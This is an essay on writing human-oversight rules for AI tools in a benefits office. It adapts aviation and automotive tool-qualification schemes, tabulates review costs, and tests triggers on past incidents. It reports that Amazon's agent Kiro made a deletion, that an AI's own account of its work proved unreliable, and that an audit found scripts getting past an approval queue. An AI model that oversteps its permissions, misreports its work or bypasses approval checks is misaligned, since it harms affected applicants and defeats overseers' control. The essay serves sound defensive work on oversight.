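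A company can also lower a rating by adding checks elsewhere in its process. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues applied the 2011 edition of the standard to 37 tools a company used to develop car software. At first, 11 tools needed qualification. After the company added some checks and restrictions, many of them as simple as reading a log file, only one did.

The analysis took an average of two days per tool, or about 74 days in total. Slotosch and colleagues assume that qualifying a tool takes at least ten days, so avoiding ten qualifications would have saved about 100 days. Staff have to repeat the added checks for as long as they use the tools, which reduces the gain. Most of the team also worked for the company that developed the analysis software. Still, the case is a good example of making a process safer without improving any single tool.

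### One summary under both schemes

Both schemes can be applied to the benefits assistant. DO-330 is designed so that other fields can use it with their own criteria. Suppose the office treats the decision letter as the counterpart of the aircraft software and rates a wrongful refusal as "major", or level C. In each row below, the AI does the same task of condensing 38 pages into one.

| How the office uses the summary | Aircraft scheme | Car scheme |
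|---|---|---|
| The officer decides from the summary without opening the papers | Criterion 1, TQL-3 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |
| The officer compares every sentence in the summary with the papers | Still TQL-3, because nobody has looked for omissions | TCL1 for fabrications but TCL3 for omissions, so TCL3 overall |
| The officer also reads the rest of the 38 pages for anything left out | No qualification | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 and no qualification |
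| The officer decides from the papers, and the summary replaces a colleague's second reading | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |

A stage-based rule would impose the same duty in all four cases. Under either engineering scheme, the office has to show that the summarizer is reliable if it relies on the summary alone, but not if an officer checks the summary fully. The second row matters most in practice, because many people would take a source check to mean comparing each sentence with its source. That comparison would catch the invented daughter but not the missing letter from the specialist.

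The schemes differ on the last row. The aircraft standard gives a lenient rating to a tool that can only miss an error, because someone else must first have made the error. The car standard puts tools that insert errors and tools that miss them in the same class. For the office, the better rating depends on how many wrongful refusals the colleague's second reading used to catch. If it caught most of them, the stricter rating is right.

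Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines TD1 as a "high degree of confidence" that the team will prevent or detect a malfunction, but gives no percentage. The doctors who missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages wouldn't meet that standard on any sensible reading. The office would need results from its own tests with planted errors before claiming TD1 for its officers.

The full check in the third row takes 76 minutes, which removes most of the reason for having a summary, but reading less requires qualification.

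### Where the comparison with engineering tools fails

Europe's aviation regulator has proposed applying the same basic test to AI. Under the proposal, set out in a paper for a September 2026 conference, an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026). An organization that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The detailed standards are still being developed. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed a draft ISO standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard planned for the end of the year.

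The first problem is that general-purpose models change often. Under DO-330, a team that changes a qualified tool has to analyze the effects. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that looks for software faults, notes that each release with new capabilities may require requalification. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) raises the same difficulty for AI models, because qualification is slow and expensive. An engineering team can keep using one version of a compiler for years, but an office that rents a model over the internet may get a new version without asking.

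Tan cites a standard result that if a tool makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 1% of summaries contain a serious error, the office would need to test 300 files and find no serious errors, and reading those files in full would take 380 hours. If the office handles 1,000 claims a year and the model changes every three months, it would test each version on 300 files and then use it on 250, so reading the real files in full would be quicker.

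Reusing the tests makes this more practical. While reading the 300 files, staff could list the facts each summary must contain. If comparing a new summary with its list took five minutes, testing the next version would take 25 hours instead of 380. The office could also insist on a contract that fixes the version for a year.

A harder problem is that nobody can fully specify a good summary. DO-330 requires a written description of what the user needs the tool to do. That is possible for a program that copies the closing balance from each bank statement, but "include everything that matters to the claim" doesn't define what matters. Even a precise specification can be the wrong one. Tan distinguishes between a check that applies a specification correctly and a specification that captures what people need, and points out that approving a specification doesn't prove it captures those needs.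 For example, a summarizer required to mention every medical document could comply by naming the specialist's letter and leaving out the falls.

Engineers sometimes avoid qualifying a complicated tool by qualifying a simpler one that checks its output. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), a report for NASA, studied this approach for programs that prove software correct. The proving program would write out its proof and a separate checker would confirm it, so the team could qualify the checker instead. This can greatly reduce the qualification work. In one of Pothon's examples, a code generator would normally need qualification at TQL-1, but it can go unqualified if the tools that verify its code are qualified at TQL-5.

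This works only if the checker doesn't share the tool's faults, so a second language model is a doubtful choice. Tan cites a study of more than 350 models that found substantially correlated errors, even among models from different companies. The office might do better with a small program that matches every figure and quotation in the summary to a page in the file. Such a program is far easier to specify than a language model, and it wouldn't change when the model did. It could also list any document the summary never cites. That would have exposed the omission of the specialist's letter, but not the omission of "on good days" from the doctor's statement.

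## Writing a review rule and testing it on past incidents

An office doesn't have to rely on a single trigger. It could use severity to decide which files get the most attention, require quick source checks everywhere and still record which tasks the AI did. To write such a rule, the office would go through these steps in order:

1. Map the tasks and what each one passes on.
2. Mark where the source drops out of view.
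3. Rate the harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it.
4. Place the checks.
5. Say what each check consists of.
6. Name who answers for it.
7. Record AI use.
8. Measure how many errors the checks catch.
9. Revise the rule.

### Mapping the work

For the benefits assistant, the first three steps fit in one table.

| Task | What it passes on | What drops out of view | Worst likely result | Can the office undo it? |
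|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule | A savings limit | The page it came from and its date | Wrongful refusals in many claims | Only by finding every affected claim |
| Summarizing | One page | The 38 pages behind it | Refusal of someone who qualifies | On appeal, months later |
| Drafting | A letter | Which statements came from the papers and which from the summary | An applicant who doesn't know what to challenge | Yes, until the appeal deadline |
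| Proposing the outcome | "Refuse" | The case for awarding the allowance | Refusal of someone who qualifies | On appeal, months later |

A task may need splitting if different checks suit its parts. Tan divided the wing spar study into 17 units and recorded what the AI did in each. One unit was writing the program that produced the part's shape. Another was judging whether the shape was adequate, which a person had to do. The benefits office could similarly separate copying a bank balance from describing how often the applicant needs help.

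The office should rate in advance how hard each type of outcome is to reverse, instead of leaving officers to rate their own claims. For example, it could class every refusal as hard to reverse and every award as easy to reverse.

### Placing and describing the checks

A check works best while the source is still easy to open and the result can still change. The best time to check the savings limit is when someone enters it in the office's database, and the best time to check the summary is before the officer sees the proposed refusal. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for AI-assisted social science that also puts human checks before later results are visible, so that people make each choice without knowing which result it will produce. The researchers didn't observe how long people spent on these checks or what they looked at.

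The office must also decide which files reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends on this as well as on appointing competent people. If reviewers saw only the files that the assistant marked as uncertain, they would never see its confident mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of the other files would reveal some of those mistakes.

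The instructions for each check should specify what to open and what to compare. Jarmak notes that a reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box, and recommends asking for evidence instead. The benefits office could ask, "Which page describes how often she needs help, and does the summary give the same frequency?" An officer who hadn't opened the doctor's report would have to guess. Anyone who has to skip a check in an emergency should record the reason and when the check will take place.

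Each check also needs one named person who can see the papers, has time to read them and can stop the letter. Jarmak suggests testing these powers with that person's own account, since an administrator's account may have permissions the reviewer's lacks. Gaube and colleagues tried their oversight template on a hiring system with two official overseers. Writing down the overseers' roles revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility.

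### What a record of AI use must hold

According to Commsrisk, an interviewee in the West Midlands case told the police inspectorate about the Copilot search while the chief constable was still denying that the force had used AI. A record attached to the claim would have shown him that it had.

For the savings limit, a useful record would look like this:

| Field | Entry | What someone could learn from it later |
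|---|---|---|
| Tool | The assistant's name and version, with the date | Which other files might have the same fault |
| Task | Finding the savings limit | Where the error entered |
| Inputs | The officer's question and the pages the tool retrieved | Whether the current limit was among them |
| Output | The tool's answer before anyone edited it | Whether the tool or a person made the mistake |
| Check | Who opened which page, when, and what they found | Whether anyone compared the figure with its source |

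*Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) similarly recommends that scientific computing teams treat a model as a named component with explicit inputs, outputs, versions and validation points. Software can fill in most of these fields. If officers spent two minutes per file filling them in by hand, 1,000 files would take about 33 hours.

The record also has to survive later edits. An officer who pastes a sentence from the summary into the letter loses any label on the summary, so the officer should copy the page reference too. Jarmak cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers searched and verified more, and repaired code better, after learning that AI had generated it. The knowledge also increased their mental workload, and its effect might fade if every file carried the same label. Since the record would contain medical and financial details, the office should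 limit who can read it and set a date for deleting it.

The AI's own account of its work can't replace a log. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten people read 29 pairs of AI sessions and judged from the text alone whether the AI had followed instructions about its process. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 compliant responses. An office that wants to know whether the assistant opened the specialist's letter should check the log of files it opened.

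### When one agent does everything

An office can still identify the stages of an agent's work if it makes the agent save each intermediate product. The benefits agent would store the rule it found, the summary, the draft and the proposed outcome separately, each with its sources. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a system of agents for economic theory that works this way. The system logs each stage, and when a quality check fails, it pauses and reports the reason, the severity and the stage to return to. The researcher can override the result but must record why. The system also always stops at one point until the researcher has chosen a central assumption of the economic model.

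The benefits agent could likewise pause until the officer confirms the eligibility test. If a product doesn't save its intermediate work, the office can only apply the strictest duty.

AI built into ordinary software is harder to track because people may not know they are using it. An office could list the features in its search, email and word-processing software that find, shorten or write content, but a supplier can add another with any update. A safer rule would require a source for every fact that decides a claim, however the officer found it. An officer who doesn't realize that AI wrote the answer at the top of a search page would still have to open the official rule.

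### What the rule would cost

We can use the 1,000 invented files with 100 AI errors to compare the time spent on checks. Suppose a final review takes six minutes and a source check takes 12, enough for six two-minute comparisons. Suppose also that 300 of the files are refusals, which are hard to reverse, and that the errors are spread evenly across all the files.

| Rule | Hours | Errors left | Errors left in the 300 refusals |
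|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Final review of every file | 100 | 62 | 19 |
| Source check of every file | 200 | 44 | 13 |
| Both checks on every file | 300 | 17 | 5 |
| Both checks on refusals, final review of the rest | 160 | 49 | 5 |

A rule triggered by AI drafting would usually lead to the second row, because the assistant drafts every letter. The last rule takes 60 more hours and removes another 13 errors, all from refusals. If the office instead chose 300 files at random for both checks, the same total number of errors would remain, but about 15 of them would be in refusals. Choosing files by severity therefore helps the office catch the errors that matter most, though it doesn't increase the number caught here.

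The source check of every file still leaves fewer errors in total than the last rule, 44 against 49. But refusals may contain more than their share of errors, perhaps because they involve more complicated evidence. If they contain more than about 40% of the errors, the last rule leaves fewer in total and still takes 40 hours less. If they contain 60%, the last rule leaves 35.

A rule based on the last row could read:

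- The policy team checks the savings limit against the official page before anyone uses it, and again whenever the law changes.
- An officer reads every letter before it goes out.
- Before a refusal goes out, a second officer opens the source for each reason given and any document that the summary doesn't cite, and notes the page numbers.
- The office keeps the AI record until the time for appeals has passed.
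- Spelling and formatting need no second person, but the author compares the text before and after.

The exemption in the last line depends on the stage. The other duties, apart from keeping the AI record, would apply even if the officer had worked without AI.

### Measuring the catch rate and revising the rule

The cost table assumes that the source check catches 80% of research and summary errors, an assumption the office would have to test. If the check caught only a third, about the same share as doctors in Biro's study caught in drafted messages, 13 errors would remain in the refusals instead of five. The office might then do better to spend the extra 60 hours reading fewer files in full. Running 100 test files through both checks would add 30 hours.

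In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, expects organizations to document the sample size, the target accuracy and the error rate they will tolerate, and to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, and a fallback such as manual processing if reviewers find the system isn't good enough. Setting the tolerated error rate in advance matters because a manager who sees a disappointing result first may be tempted to call it acceptable.

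*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate in the log with the AI's measured error rate, since someone who never overrides a system known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing it. If one file in ten contains an error and an officer catches half of the errors, the chance of no corrections in 100 files is less than 1%. Over ten files it is about 60%, so a short run without corrections is weak evidence that the officer isn't reviewing.

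### Eight incidents and four triggers

Before adopting a rule, an office can test it on past incidents. Most of the incidents in the table below appear in earlier sections. Few of those involved an AI that acted without a person, but Uber's treatment of its drivers did. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts if it suspected fraud or their ratings were too low, and permanently closed some accounts if ratings stayed low. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

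If any of the first three triggers in the table applies, a second person does a final review before the text or action takes effect. The fourth applies when nobody has compared a claim with its source, and someone then makes that comparison. "Catch" and "miss" are judgments about what would probably have happened.

| Incident | AI drafted | AI decided | Serious or irreversible harm | No source check |
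|---|---|---|---|---|
| The West Ham match | No duty | No duty | Duty, miss | Duty, catch |
| References in Hancock's court declaration | Duty, miss | No duty | Duty, miss | Duty, catch |
| References in the PNAS commentary | No duty | No duty | No duty | Duty, catch |
| Advice from Amazon's outdated wiki | No duty | No duty | Duty, uncertain | Duty, catch only if the checker notices the page's age |
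| Deletion by Amazon's agent Kiro | Unclear | Duty, catch | Duty, catch | No duty |
| The victim's statement in *R v Gibson* | Duty, miss | No duty | Duty, miss | Duty, miss |
| Judge Wingate's order | Duty, catch | No duty | Duty, catch | Duty, catch |
| Uber's blocked drivers | No duty | Duty, catch | Duty, catch | Unclear |

The drafting trigger applies in three cases and probably catches one error. That error is in Wingate's order, where a reader who knew the case would have noticed the names of people unconnected to it. The deciding trigger applies only to Kiro and Uber, but it does well in both because a person would have had to approve the action first. For Uber, "catch" means only that a person would have made the decision, since the published summary doesn't give the number of mistaken suspensions. Amazon disputes that AI caused either of its incidents.

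The severity trigger applies in seven of the eight cases, but the final review that follows misses three of the errors. If the trigger also led to a source check, it would probably catch the false match and Hancock's references, which is a reason to choose the trigger and the check separately. The PNAS references would still be missed because a short commentary seems harmless, so a rule also needs a quick check of every reference. A source check wouldn't catch the problem in *Gibson*, since the statement's facts came from the victim. A reviewer could have caught it by reading the officer's instruction to Copilot, which is a good reason to record inputs.

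These results depend heavily on which incidents are in the table. Four of the eight involve invented material, which is easy to prove, so source checks look more effective than they would if more of the incidents were omissions. Many omissions are never discovered. The table also leaves out errors that a final reviewer caught in time, because those never became incidents.

Hindsight makes the checks look easier too. A reviewer wouldn't have known that the West Ham match was the claim to look up. If the police document had contained 60 factual claims, checking each for two minutes would have taken two hours. There is also little field evidence on how reviewers behave. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The table is therefore useful for finding gaps in a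 draft rule, but not for estimating how many errors the rule would prevent. An office could get closer to an estimate by applying the rule to its own successful appeals and to a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

### How rules fail in use

An organisation can escape an oversight duty by giving the task another name. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers it dealt with described their automated recruitment tools as decision support, but the evidence it saw indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In its case study, a hiring manager is trained to review every candidate's score. The manager reads the answers of candidates marked green, but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. Only the successful candidates get a human decision, although the process is officially the same for everyone.

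The benefits office could have the same problem if officers read award files carefully but sign refusals without reading them closely. An average review time across all files would not show this, so the office should measure review time for refusals separately. It should also define "deciding" by how often officers depart from the AI's proposal, whatever the supplier calls the tool.

If a court punishes lawyers for failing to declare AI use but an unnecessary declaration has no downside for them, a cautious law firm will put one on every document, and judges will learn to ignore it. A declaration that names the passages AI affected and the sources someone checked is harder to copy from one document to the next. It also takes longer to write, so it is better kept for documents where a reader would use it.

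Signing without reading is the hardest failure to prevent because the record looks perfect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers consistently get more material than they can handle. It cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, so some of the people meant to provide human judgment had apparently handed over the whole task.

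The benefits office can work out when this would happen. Reviewing 1,000 files under its rule takes 160 hours. If claims double and the staff doesn't grow, the 600 refusals alone will need 180 hours, so officers won't be able to keep up even if they stop reviewing awards. Unless the rule specifies which letters must wait, officers will probably just read faster.

Software can also undermine a rule. Jarmak built a queue to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them, but an audit later found ways around it, including scripts that went ahead when a required component was missing. The benefits office can test for this by having a reviewer reject a dummy letter, then switching off the approval system and trying to send the letter. If it goes out, a reviewer's rejection doesn't block a letter when the approval system is down.
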